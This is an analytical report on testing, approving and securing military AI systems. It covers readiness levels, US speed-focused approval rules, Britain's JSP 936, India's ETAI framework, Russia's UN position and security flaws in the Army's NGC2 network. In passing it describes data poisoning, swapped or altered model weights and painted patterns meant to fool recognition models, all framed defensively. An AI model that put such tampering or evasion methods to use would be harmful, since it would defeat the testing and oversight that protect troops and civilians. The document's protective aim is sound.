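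### What a technology readiness level leaves out

The Pentagon usually rates a technology's maturity using technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 to 9 that NASA devised. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principles. At level 4, parts work together in a laboratory. Level 7 requires a prototype to work in an operational environment, and level 9 requires the actual system to have worked successfully there.

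The scale suits a new engine or radio fairly well because these tend to fail in predictable and repeatable ways. But one demonstration tests a system only under the conditions at that time and place. A drone could reach level 7 in a cool Colorado spring and then overheat in the Mojave in July.

The gap is wider for a learned model. Developers might install the vehicle model from the earlier examples on a drone, fly it over a summer meadow and see launchers appear correctly on a commander's map. The drone may then qualify for level 7, even if nobody has tried the model over snow, counted its false alarms among a thousand lorries or checked the labels on its training images. The demonstration mainly shows that the parts work together. Browne and Bailey warn that programmes may call an AI component ready after this kind of integration test and overlook faults in the algorithm.

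A readiness level also does not account for later changes. If developers retrain the model, the drone and its wiring stay the same, so a programme could easily keep quoting the old level. The enemy can also make the level out of date by repainting its launchers.

Browne and Bailey would keep the idea of stages but add five criteria:

- **Alignment** is how closely the system's behaviour follows its commanders' goals, the law and the rules for using force. Testers could set up scenarios with no-strike zones or a sudden ceasefire and look for violations.
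- **Justified confidence** requires test evidence from varied and difficult conditions, including error rates and known ways of failing. Officials must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable for the mission.
- **Governance** covers responsibility for the system over time, such as control of model versions, a way to shut it down, channels for operators to report problems and contracts that let the military inspect and update the model.
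- **Data readiness** concerns whether the training and test data are accurate, varied and plentiful enough for the mission, and whether developers can add to them as conditions change.
- **Human readiness** depends on whether users are trained, know the system's limits and have procedures for acting on its output.

A system has to reach the minimum on every criterion. If officials scored a drone 9 out of 10 on four criteria and 2 on data readiness, it would fail despite its average of 7.6. In the Mojave, several drones might have failed on human readiness alone, because soldiers were still learning to fly them.

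Officials would still have to choose the minimums. Browne and Bailey accept that deciding what is "aligned enough" is partly a value judgment, and that no amount of testing can give complete assurance. A strict gate can also make a system less useful, for example if a drone breaks off whenever it is slightly unsure where a no-strike zone begins. The gates take time too, since a model may need thousands of simulated missions to provide the evidence for justified confidence.

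### Rules that favour speed

The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless a statute imposes them. The board can presumably waive much of the Pentagon's operational testing manual, since the manual is not a statute. The strategy also requires the Pentagon to adopt the most capable general-purpose models within 30 days of their release.

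Slow approvals in the past explain part of the hurry. According to War on the Rocks, a single authorisation to run software on a government network can take 12 to 18 months. If a supplier released a new model every three months, the authorised one would be four to six versions behind when troops first used it. War on the Rocks considers the removal of many of these barriers overdue, but objects that a board with the power to waive rules can't supply the missing testers, computers and data. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by half, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list.

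The Pentagon set July 2026 as the deadline for first demonstrations of the strategy's priority AI projects. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon missed the deadline and said nothing about the projects' status.

Hegseth signed more detailed rules on 28 September 2026 for equipment that detects or stops drones, whether or not it uses AI. According to ExecutiveGov, the rules require lawyers to finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. If tests point to low or manageable risk, officials must issue an interim, conditional or time-limited approval so that troops can use the system while others complete the paperwork. Each service must use other services' test results and may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.

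Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the joint task force in charge of counter-drone work. If an official hasn't answered within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. A corrected version of the memo, dated 5 November, mainly changed which lawyers handle the reviews. It also requires officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

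Some of these rules could improve safety as well as speed. Every approval step has a named owner and a deadline. A purchase counts as a success under the memo only once operators have the training and permission to use the equipment lawfully and safely, a requirement similar to Browne and Bailey's human readiness. The 10-day limit starts only when lawyers have the information they need, so it does not by itself shorten the tests. But an official who is unsure now has a strong reason to approve, because superiors will see the record of a refusal at once, while a bad approval may cause no visible trouble for months.

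The rule against repeated reviews depends on what counts as a material change. As with the attack drone, retraining a model should count, even if the equipment looks the same.

Project Agincourt is due to create its new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. In a letter of 19 October 2026, the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity and which it cuts. They promised that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", according to MeriTalk. Commanders in the Pacific and Europe could choose different mixes of equipment. The letter gives no start date for operational testing, but the Army is already working to field autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and other systems faster by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review.

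A promise to judge systems by performance instead of paperwork addresses part of the criticism of readiness levels. That standard would have favoured a drone that held up in the Mojave over one that was merely well marketed. But some paperwork, such as a record of the data used to train a model, gives officials information that no exercise can provide.

### When waiting does more harm

Army Secretary Dan Driscoll argued after the Mojave exercise that moving too slowly was the greater danger, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*. A simple example shows how this can be true. Suppose drones attack a base ten times a month, and a new jammer would stop six of those attacks. Delaying the jammer for six more months of testing would let through 36 attacks that it could have stopped. If the testing improved the jammer so that it stopped seven in ten, the improved version would need three years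 of use to make up for the delay.

The Army could also install the first jammer now and improve it later. In that case, waiting helps only if the early version does harm of its own, for instance by cutting off a medical helicopter's navigation. Before fielding, testers should therefore concentrate on danger to friendly forces and civilians, and they can measure some of the jammer's effectiveness in use. Interim approval makes sense under these conditions, but the argument for it is much weaker if nobody urgently needs the system or if its main risk falls on people it does not protect.

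Field use also reveals faults that don't appear in the laboratory. Anduril says its Altius and Ghost drones struggled early in the war in Ukraine, where electronic warfare left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15%. Engineers then worked alongside Ukrainian units, and their feedback led to a substantial redesign, Ghost X. The company says "an 85 percent solution" today is far better than a perfect one that arrives too late. Armies with this kind of experience can be hard to match. During an exercise in Germany in 2026, Ukrainian drone operators knocked an American armoured brigade out of the simulated battle, according to Sky News Arabia.

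A product that fails early can still prove useful. Within a year of the collision off California involving one of Saronic's boats, US forces used a Saronic boat to help rescue a stranded helicopter crew during the war with Iran. The boat used in the rescue may have been a different model, but cancelling the whole effort after the collision could have left the Navy without a useful boat.

### What a successful trial can hide

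Even a large exercise is short compared with years of service. One cavalry troop at Fort Irwin had 11 drones. If each had flown ten times a day for ten days, the troop would have made 1,100 flights. A fault that sends a drone towards friendly troops once in 2,000 flights would have about a 58% chance of not appearing during the exercise (0.9995¹¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.58). If the Army then made 200,000 flights a year, the fault would occur in about 100 of them.

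Competitions can also produce the wrong winner. Suppose one drone hits 80% of its targets and another hits 70%. If each makes 20 attacks, the worse drone has nearly a 30% chance of hitting at least as many targets as the better one. Testers would need about 290 attacks with each drone to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Project Agincourt's exercises could still reveal that a drone can't take off or loses its link, but they will be less useful for telling which of two mostly reliable drones is better.

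Trial results may not transfer to other places. Soldiers in the Mojave often flew much shorter distances than the makers advertise, partly because they had to share the airspace, so the trial provided little evidence about longer flights. More than 100 people ran computer simulations of neighbouring divisions, parts of III Armored Corps and enemy threats, according to DVIDS's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*. Simulation can put NGC2 under a heavy load of data that would be too costly to produce with real units. But simulated scouts may send tidier reports than frightened real ones, so a system that handles simulated reports well may still mishandle real ones.

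This is also a risk when one service accepts another's results. A counter-drone system that worked over an empty range may mistake light aircraft for drones near a busy airport. The new user should reuse the old results where the conditions match and test the system where they differ, which may take days instead of months. For software with a learned model, this works only if the first tester recorded the conditions in enough detail for someone else to compare them.

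Combat offers the most realistic evidence, but failures harm troops and civilians, and nobody controls the conditions. Units notice when a drone crashes, but they may never learn that it flew past a hidden launcher or that the target it destroyed was a decoy. A good combat record also covers only one enemy at one time, and Ukraine's experience shows how quickly jamming can make that record an unreliable guide to performance.

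Another difficulty with interim approvals is that troops come to depend on equipment that was meant to be provisional. In 2006, Patriot's testers were under pressure to release an upgrade on the promise that its faults would be fixed later. A time limit helps only if someone has the authority to let the approval lapse and the test results to support that decision. For a counter-drone system with a learned model, the approval could list the missing tests, such as trials near civilian aircraft, and restrict the system to bases without civilian air traffic until testers have completed them.

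## Life-cycle rules in Britain, India and Russia

Britain has tried to settle in advance who may approve a military AI system and who must withdraw it. Its main rulebook is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. India launched a framework for evaluating its armed forces' AI at about the same time, and Russia has set out its approach mostly in papers for the United Nations. Outsiders know far more about the British rules than about India's or Russia's, so most of the detail here is about Britain.

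### What JSP 936 covers

JSP 936 applies to ministry staff from the first idea for a system until its disposal. It covers weapons as well as decision aids, including software that recognises objects in surveillance images, tools for planning logistics and language models in personnel work. It does not cover search engines, predictive text or low-risk uses of office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot. In the text, "must" marks a compulsory step and "should" marks recommended practice.

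The compulsory steps allow some flexibility. In a cover note, the ministry describes much of the policy as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools were still in development. A team that can't meet a requirement has to assess and manage the extra risk. Systems already in service need to comply only as far as possible. JSP 936 is a ministry policy, not a statute, so it binds suppliers only through their contracts.

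The ministry has published Part 1, the directive, but not Part 2, the guidance on how to comply. Outsiders therefore cannot see the method for assessing ethical risk or the detailed duties of the senior officers who oversee AI, both of which Part 1 leaves to Part 2. The ministry promised to review the policy at least every two years, which made the first review due by November 2026.

### Planning the drone and rating its risk

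Suppose the British Army wants a surveillance drone with a model that finds missile launchers in video and reports their positions to an analyst. The drone carries no weapon, but artillery may fire at those positions.

The team must take legal advice at the start and identify its Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). Each large organisation within the ministry, such as the Army, appoints one. The RAISO must make sure that the Army has people and procedures for testing the drone. If the risk is medium or high, the senior responsible owner, who answers for the whole project, must tell the RAISO about it.

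The planning documents have to include steps for meeting the ministry's five ethical principles, which cover the system's effects on people, human responsibility, users' understanding, the reduction of bias and harm, and reliability. The plan should also explhow the Army will monitor the model and deal with obsolete hardware, software and data. A separate hazard analysis must list the new dangers that AI brings. If it shows that the model could report a fuel lorry as a launcher, the designers of the wider system have to address that risk, perhaps by adding a second sensor. For riskier projects, the team should also record why it wants AI instead of an existing technology, and senior officials should agree. If the reasons are weak, the project would go back before anyone collected images.

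The ethical risk assessment determines who has to approve the project. The team considers how likely each harm is and how bad it would be, and gives the project one overall rating:

| Ethical risk that remains | Where the project goes for approval |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally ministers |
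| Major | A body that oversees all of defence, such as the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, here the Army, which may delegate the decision |

Projects get special attention if their AI contributes to the use of force or if its use is novel or contentious. If the risk is high enough, the project team must refer such a project to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, which handles AI policy for the ministry. If the risk is unacceptable, for example because severe harm is already occurring, the ministry must halt development or use until it can manage the risk.

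The rating measures residual risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard is in place and works as intended, so it can be too optimistic. The drone team might start at "severe", because a false report could lead to an attack on civilians, and then count the analyst's check as a safeguard and lower the rating to "moderate". The decision would then stay inside the Army. But experiments on automation bias suggest that busy analysts might accept nearly everything the model flags. If they do, the check is a weaker safeguard than the team assumed, and the approval has come from too low a level. Before letting the check lower the rating, reviewers should ask how many false reports analysts caught in trials.

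### Data, development and supplier evidence

The essential record in data collection is provenance, which shows where each image came from and what happened to it before training. The ministry requires this record for its own images and for those from suppliers. It wants to know that the data suit the purpose, that their use is legal and ethical, and that nobody has planted weaknesses in them. Under JSP 936, the managers in charge of the project have to name someone responsible for the correctness of the data, but the document does not specify which post. Images without a known origin would fail the provenance requirement, so the team would have to replace them or justify the added risk.

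The team must also keep three separate sets of data, which the ministry calls training, test and verification data. Developers train the model on the training data and use the test data to decide when it is good enough. A separate team then checks the finished model on the verification data. All three sets should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For the drone, this means images from a sensor like its own, taken across the full range of operating conditions, which the ministry calls the operational design domain.

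"Balanced" can mean that the dataset has a larger share of launchers than the drone will meet, so that the model learns to recognise them. This helps in training but can distort verification. JSP 936 recommends that a team splitting one dataset into three check that each part has the same characteristics as the whole, so the verification part will also have this larger share. If one vehicle in ten is a launcher, the vehicle model from the earlier examples would have a precision of 67%, instead of the 15% it had when launchers were one in 100. The verification team can correct for the difference or, as the ministry recommends where possible, collect its own images.

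The RAISO must also be satisfied that foreign data meet British policy, supported by a statement of AI ethics assurance. Ukraine's Avengers images will be a large practical test of this rule. The images have to stay inside Ukraine's system, so British firms will probably have to examine their provenance there or rely on Ukrainian records.

During development, engineers normally trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. They can do this for a rule that the drone must stay below 2,000 metres, but not for "recognise launchers", because training spreads that ability across the model's internal numbers. The ministry instead requires them to show that the training method and the data together meet the intention behind the requirement. They must also justify the software libraries they use and supply a record of the model's assumptions, known errors and weaknesses.

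This record matters if the team starts from an existing model. Before anyone reuses or retrains that model, the person who answers for a given risk, called the risk owner, must have enough information to understand the danger. If the supplier won't say whether the model was trained on images taken at dusk, for example, the risk owner has good reason to reject it.

The ministry must be as confident in AI from a supplier as in AI it builds itself. Ministry teams must require suppliers to demonstrate their competence, and a supplier that builds on open-source software must explain convincingly why this does not undermine confidence in the result. If the evidence is insufficient, the ministry may have to do extra checks itself.

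Whether the Army can retrain a model depends on its contracts. JSP 936 recommends that contracts cover access to data, algorithms and models throughout a system's life, but CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) argues that standard British defence contracts do not secure the data rights and long-term assurance that AI needs. Under such a contract, the Army could own 200 drones but be unable to retrain their model after the enemy repaints its launchers.

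### Testing and the safety case

Testers must show that the model works across its operating envelope, including at the edges, and that it behaves safely outside it. If the envelope runs from 500 to 2,000 metres in daylight, they would test at both heights and in the last usable light, then at 2,500 metres and at night. In those outside conditions, the drone must do something safe, such as withholding its reports, but it does not have to recognise launchers.

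The team must set performance targets and show, with confidence that matches the risk, that the system meets them. Like the American manual on operational testing, JSP 936 contains no pass mark or minimum number of trials. Where AI replaces people, the team may be able to use a standard called "globally at least equivalent", which requires the new method to be at least as good overall as the old one.

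An overall comparison can hide a serious weakness. Suppose analysts find 80% of launchers both by day and by night, while another drone's model finds 92% by day and 70% by night. If half of the test missions take place at night, the model averages 81% and passes. An army that flew mostly at night would then find fewer launchers than before. The target should reflect the missions the Army expects to fly, and testers should report the night-time result separately.

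The main safety document is the safety case, which uses a structured argument and evidence to show that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The drone would need one to fly even without AI, and the team must add the risks from its AI. One claim might be that a false report will not lead directly to an attack. To support it, the team could show that analysts see the original video, have time to study it, and rejected nearly all false reports in trials. If they rejected only half, the argument would fail, and the team would have to change the display, the procedures or the model.

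Where appropriate, the team must also show that it complies with two defence standards, 00-055 on software safety and 00-056 on the safety of whole systems. Some systems will still be too unpredictable or complex to assure. If this leaves too much risk, the ministry must not use AI for the task.

### Handing over, monitoring and withdrawing the drone

When the drone enters service, the Army must have a clear statement of the limits within which it is approved to operate, and another explaining where people exercise control and who is accountable in each agreed use. If the Army first used the drone to warn convoys and later wanted to direct artillery with it, it would have to re-examine both statements.

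A drone may also pass from one organisation to another, for example from the ministry's equipment buyers to the Army. The first organisation's RAISO must make sure that the receiving organisation has set up proper accountability. The receiving organisation's RAISO must understand and accept the risk, and so has a chance to refuse the drone if its records are incomplete.

Once a system is in service, the Army must monitor whether conditions remain inside the envelope and whether the model still performs acceptably. JSP 936 specifies only an "appropriate rate" for this monitoring. For important or risky decisions, an expert should also check the model's output. Documents and images made with the help of AI must carry a statement that AI was used. The American report on the Chinese ship apparently had no such statement.

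Monitoring recall takes a lot of work because someone has to search unflagged video for the misses. In the earlier example, only about one vehicle in 940 in that video was a launcher. Analysts will notice many of the false alarms because they review what the system flags, but a unit that relied on their complaints could believe that recall was steady when it had fallen sharply.

Each year, the Army's executive board must send the Second Permanent Under Secretary a statement of AI ethical assurance, based on evidence that others can audit. If the drone behaves outside acceptable bounds, the Army must take it out of use until officials at the right level have reviewed it. The rule for stopping is clear, but it works only if the team has defined the bounds beforehand and someone is measuring whether the drone stays within them.

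### Updating and disposal

If developers retrain the model on images of newly painted launchers, testers must check that it recognises them and can still do everything it could before. If it has lost any of its older abilities, it would go back to the developers. The Army must also show that the model still performs satisfactorily after a substantial change to the drone, such as a new processor. If an update materially changes what the project covers or produces, and so its overall risk, the team must repeat the ethical risk assessment, which may move the decision to a higher level.

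JSP 936 gives the least detail on disposal. The policy formally covers it, as does the "Secure by Design" approach that the ministry requires. But the public text sets out no separate stage for retiring a model, requires no AI-specific disposal certificate and names nobody to confirm that the last copy is gone. Other rules fill part of the gap. For example, a model trained on secret images is itself at least secret, so the Army can't leave it on a discarded laptop. The drone team could make disposal easier by keeping a list of every installed copy from the first release.

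### How far British practice has followed

By October 2025, 17 defence organisations had appointed a RAISO, including the Army and the nuclear weapons company AWE. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which summarises these officers' first statements, describes the work as "at a formative stage". More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. All the statements reported a need for more qualified and experienced people, which the ministry identified as the biggest challenge. Organisations also wanted more consistent contract terms, and the ministry accepted that some of them lacked the knowledge to be good customers.

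These are organisations' accounts of themselves. The published summary contains no count of AI systems, failed tests or halted projects, and it mentions recommendations without listing them. The summary is good evidence that the posts exist and that some procedures have changed, but it can't show whether a RAISO has ever stopped a faulty system. Outsiders also can't check the ministry's conclusion that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity.

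*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) gives a more independent account. It draws on 15 interviews with officials and companies, held between August and October 2025. Interviewees saw "pockets of excellence" in the ministry's testing and legal review of technology in general, but called its assurance of AI "nascent" and "not mature". JSP 936 had given people a common starting point, though they wanted more detail. One interviewee said that colleagues valued assurance less than "running toward delivery".

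Outside companies that offer to check AI often can't see the training data or learn exactly how the armed forces will use a system, and no certification scheme shows which of these companies are competent. Developers can test their own products, but interviewees compared this to marking one's own homework. One official hoped that the government would set the criteria, companies would test against them, and the government would then validate the results itself or through a third party.

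Fifteen anonymous interviews, some of them about policing and intelligence, can't show how common these problems are. But the interviewees, like the RAISOs, described a shortage of skills. Both groups may have had reason to stress it, since officials want more staff and companies want contracts, but the shortage would also explain why the ministry relies on outside testers.

The *AI Practitioner's Handbook*, which the Defence AI Centre published in 2026, supplies some of the missing detail. Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a law firm's guide to the handbook, describes templates for model cards, which the Pentagon also recommends, and for system cards, which would cover the whole drone, including the environment it works in. The handbook also sets out what evidence teams need at each stage and when they should refer a problem upwards. Its material on law, ethics and governance was unfinished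 when Whittaker wrote. The templates make compliance easier, but they don't show how many teams fill them in, or how well.

The UK Ministry of Defence has also begun to compare suppliers' models directly. Its *Launching the AI Model Arena* announced a platform that can assess up to 100 models at once on performance, reliability, robustness and security. The platform went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* (2026). The announcement says the Arena will provide the same insight as more intensive reviews in much less time, but it also describes the Arena as a first selection before fuller tests. The second description is more plausible because a test of the model alone can't replace a test of the whole drone it runs on.

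Luck can also raise the winner's score, as it can when testers try many versions of one drone. If 100 models were each right about 80% of the time, with independent errors, the best score on 200 images would probably be about 87%. The winner therefore needs another test on new images.

Everyday use of AI gets less attention. The ministry does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what AI produces, according to a freedom of information request reported in November by Thomas (2026) in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*. This may be consistent with JSP 936, which excludes low-risk office tools and makes users responsible for checking their output. But policy documents can influence what the armed forces buy or how they use it, and without a central record the ministry would struggle to find every document affected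 by a faulty tool.

Pressure for speed is growing in Britain too. In June 2026 the head of the armed forces announced a Rapid AI Delivery Task Force, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* (2026). War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) calls for mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI. JSP 936 already makes testing mandatory for the systems it covers. The ministry could show whether it enforces this rule by publishing how many systems have failed and what happened to them.

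### India's framework for trustworthy AI

India's Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework dates from 17 October 2024. General Anil Chauhan, the Chief of Defence Staff, launched it with Samir V. Kamat, head of the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the state agency that develops much of India's military technology. DRDO's official notice, *Framework & Guidelines to integrate Trustworthy AI into critical defence operations unveiled* (2024), presents ETAI as central to India's plans for using trustworthy AI in critical operations. Chauhan said the systems must work as intended and withstand enemy attacks, according to Central Chronicle's *AI is revolutionising modern warfare*.

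The framework's five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. According to The Week's *Defence ops to get smarter* (2024), the framework also sets criteria for judging whether a system meets them, and the accompanying guidelines give developers measures to apply as they build it. The government portal IndiaAI calls the approach risk-based, so a drone that helps to direct artillery should presumably face stricter checks than a program that orders spare parts.

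An evaluator might measure the reliability of an Indian surveillance drone by comparing its model's recall in clear weather, monsoon rain and mountain snow. To test safety and security, the evaluator could try to fool the model with painted patterns. These examples illustrate what the principles could require, and India is not known to have run such tests.

Britain's principles include human responsibility, which JSP 936 turns into named posts, approval levels and yearly statements. India's five principles all describe qualities of the system, and it is less clear who in India could refuse a system that scored badly. Gowri (2026) describes a Defence AI Council that gives strategic guidance and a Defence AI Project Agency that helps the Army, Navy and Air Force adopt AI, but neither role includes the power to reject a particular system.

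The evaluator's independence matters too. The Scientific Analysis Group, which developed the framework, is a DRDO laboratory, and DRDO also develops weapons. If DRDO built the drone, an evaluator from the Army or another outside body would have less reason to overlook faults in the model, though DRDO's engineers may be best able to find them.

Nearly two years after the launch, Gowri was still proposing that India establish comprehensive regulatory mechanisms for AI in defence operations. The Indian law firm JSA praises the country's policies but criticises weak coordination and a lack of legal enforceability, and mentions proposals for a Defence AI Regulatory Authority. The criticism about enforceability needs some care because JSP 936 is not a law either. A military order can be enough if it makes evaluation compulsory and gives someone the power to reject a system.

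The launch shows that India's most senior officer and main defence research agency support the idea of evaluation. India could show that the framework changes practice by publishing a case in which a system failed an ETAI evaluation or developers changed a system because of one. No such case seems to be public.

### What Russia has told the United Nations

Russia has presented its policy mainly as a position in international talks. After the UN General Assembly's December 2024 resolution on military AI, it sent the UN a national contribution setting out its principles. Russia has since treated that document as its main statement, citing it as the detailed account of its position in a speech to the General Assembly's disarmament committee and referring readers to it again in a June 2026 paper (Russian Federation, 2026).

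The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025) compiles elements of submissions from Russia and other countries. The Secretary-General prepared it without prejudice to any state's own position, so a government's inclusion in the report does not mean that the UN has verified its practices.

Russia has been more specific in papers for UN talks on autonomous weapons, though these don't cover decision aids. The papers list several ways of keeping control over a weapon:

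- To reduce errors, developers should make it more reliable and better able to tolerate faults.
- Before use, testers should try it in realistic operating conditions.
- In use, commanders can limit its targets and the time, area and scale of its operation, and people should be able to intervene and deactivate it.
- Only people who have mastered the procedures should receive permission to operate it.
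- Officials should monitor its manufacture and its eventual disposal, both of single parts and of the whole weapon.

Several of these resemble British or American rules. A limit on area and time is part of an operating envelope. Russia's mention of disposal is more explicit than anything specific to AI in the public part of JSP 936. Restricting operation to trained and authorised people gives some protection against misuse, but preventing an intruder from altering a model over a network requires technical security controls.

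The list applies almost as well to a conventional missile as to a learned model. It has no separate item for the origin of training data, the accuracy of labels or the retesting of a retrained model. A drone with reliable motors and a trained crew, built in a well-supervised factory, could still mistake lorries for launchers because of its training images. Realistic trials might reveal this error, but the list does not specify how many trials are enough or who judges the results.

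Russia accepts that people must remain in control of such weapons, but it wants each state to choose how, and it opposes new binding rules. The list therefore describes good practice to other governments and does not establish what a Russian commander must do before using a drone. The Russian armed forces may have detailed internal rules, as most armed forces do for weapons, but outsiders can't judge them from these papers.

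Public evidence of practice is sparse and comes largely from the war in Ukraine. According to War on the Rocks, a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of civilian deaths from a weapon with no human involvement. The report does not establish whether the drone malfunctioned, what tests it had passed or what limits its operators had set, but it suggests that Russia is already using weapons of the kind its UN papers discuss.

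### How the three compare

| | Britain | India | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Depends on the ethical risk, from the organisation running the project up to ministers | Two defence bodies guide and support adoption; who can reject a system is unclear | Each state chooses its own form of control; who approves a Russian system is unclear |
| Do the rules bind? | Yes, for ministry staff, with room for exceptions; not a statute | A framework with guidelines; critics say it can't be enforced in law | The UN papers state a position and do not bind Russian commanders |
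| What is monitored after fielding | Operating conditions and performance, with a yearly statement to a senior official | Unclear from public accounts | Disposal is on Russia's list; checking a model's accuracy in use is not |

The gaps for India and Russia are in public knowledge, and either country might test a launcher recogniser more thoroughly than Britain does and keep the results secret. Britain's weaknesses are easier to see partly because its ministry publishes its rules and lets officials talk to researchers. An ally or supplier that receives an Indian or Russian system without its test records would have to repeat much of the testing. The same applies to a British system if the ministry withholds the evidence behind its safety case.

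The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November, provides a common international minimum. Governments that endorse it accept that military AI should have well-defined uses and be rigorously tested within those uses throughout its life cycle. If a system keeps learning or is continually updated, they should check, for instance through monitoring, that its critical safety features have not deteriorated. They should also be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and provides for no inspections. Almost 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, including Britain but not India or Russia. Its standing is now uncertain because the United States has become less willing to support international statements on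 military AI. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States sided with Russia against UN resolutions in 2025. Those votes make it doubtful that the United States will press others to keep the declaration's commitments, although they did not cancel its own endorsement. The General Assembly nevertheless agreed to hold informal exchanges on military AI in 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin.

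## Keeping unauthorised people out of military AI

Officials test and approve a particular version of a system, so their work loses much of its value if an intruder can change that version afterwards. Gabriele Chiulli, the US Army's chief technology officer, raised this concern about Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a battlefield network that soldiers later tried in the Mojave Desert. In an internal memo dated 5 September 2025, Chiulli told colleagues to treat the prototype as "very high risk". Chiulli was also the prototype's authorising official, the person who decides whether software may run on a military network.

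According to the memo, which Reuters reported in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025), any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their security clearance or job. The system kept no log of what users did. It also ran third-party applications that the Army had not checked. One of these had 25 serious vulnerabilities in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment.

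Each weakness made the others worse. An intruder with one stolen password could have read everything, and because there were no logs, nobody would have known. Chiulli thought an enemy might gain lasting access that the Army could not detect. The vulnerability counts are less informative because some of the 200 may have been harmless.

Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes another passage, in which Chiulli describes "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight. Anduril, which leads the project under a $100 million contract, had boasted of a working prototype in a battlefield test only eight weeks after winning the contract.

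### The replies and the later system

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process for ranking and reducing security risks. The Army told reporters it had dealt with the problems, according to Collins (2025). Anduril called the memo an "outdated snapshot", and Palantir, one of its partners, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in the Palantir platform.

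Palantir's statement could be true without addressing the memo's criticisms, which were mostly about how the whole system controlled access and admitted other companies' software. The Army's reply is plausible, because officials review prototypes to find such faults. But neither the Army nor Anduril published evidence that the faults had been fixed.

Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (August 2026) reports that NGC2 now combines more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers, and that the Army has turned away suppliers that could not meet its security requirements. Every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the operational system, and scanning continues while soldiers use it. Army Cyber Command has also assessed the system's defences alongside the trials.

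In one recent test, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. Axios does not report what they found. Automatic quarantine can contain an intruder quickly, but a false alarm during a battle would take away a tool that troops need.

These measures mainly address Chiulli's complaint about unchecked software. Officials have said less publicly about whether NGC2 now lets soldiers open only the data they are cleared for, or whether it records what they open. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division tested the system, called it "ready but not done".

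Ellis also described an early version of the tablet software that made soldiers enter long passwords repeatedly, while wearing combat gloves and riding in moving vehicles. A soldier who did this 40 times a day, at 30 seconds each, would lose 20 minutes and have a good reason to leave the tablet unlocked. Suppliers redesigned the software so that soldiers log in once and other checks run in the background. With this design, an enemy who captures a tablet after login might also gain access, so the Army needs a way to cut off a lost device remotely.

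### What an intruder might go after

An AI system has more parts to protect than ordinary software does, including its weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

| What needs protection | What an intruder could do | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add false examples, or learn what the army knows about its enemy | Records of origin; limits on who can change the data |
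| Model weights | Steal or alter the model | Isolated networks; signed fingerprints |
| Update channel | Install a different model | Digital signatures; approval by a second person |
| Live inputs | Send false images or positions | Encrypted links; comparison between sensors |
| Outputs | Read a target list, or change it on its way to a commander | Access by role; encryption; logs |

Under role-based access, people can see and do only what their jobs require. For the vehicle model from the earlier examples, annotators could label images but not approve the finished dataset. Developers could train the model but not install it on drones, and analysts could see its reports but not its weights.

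Suppose 2,000 people have full access, and each account has a 0.1% chance of being taken over by an intruder in a given year. The chance that an intruder gets at least one account is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. If only 20 of those people can change the model, the chance that an intruder gets at least one of those 20 accounts is about 2%. The risk would be higher if intruders concentrated on them, so these accounts need extra protection.

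The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) recommends limiting devices and service accounts, as well as people, to the access they need. Programs use service accounts to act without a person logging in. For example, an AI agent that only needs to read shipping records should not have an account that can edit them.

Logs record who opened or changed what. They can reveal a possible intrusion, such as an analyst's account copying 40,000 training images at three in the morning, but they don't stop it. Someone has to review the logs, and the people whose actions they record must not be able to edit them.

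Isolating a training network from the internet and other military networks makes it harder to steal or alter a model remotely. But staff still have to bring in images and software, perhaps on a disk, and someone may already have tampered with them. Isolation can also slow retraining, and Maven's staff sometimes wanted better algorithms overnight.

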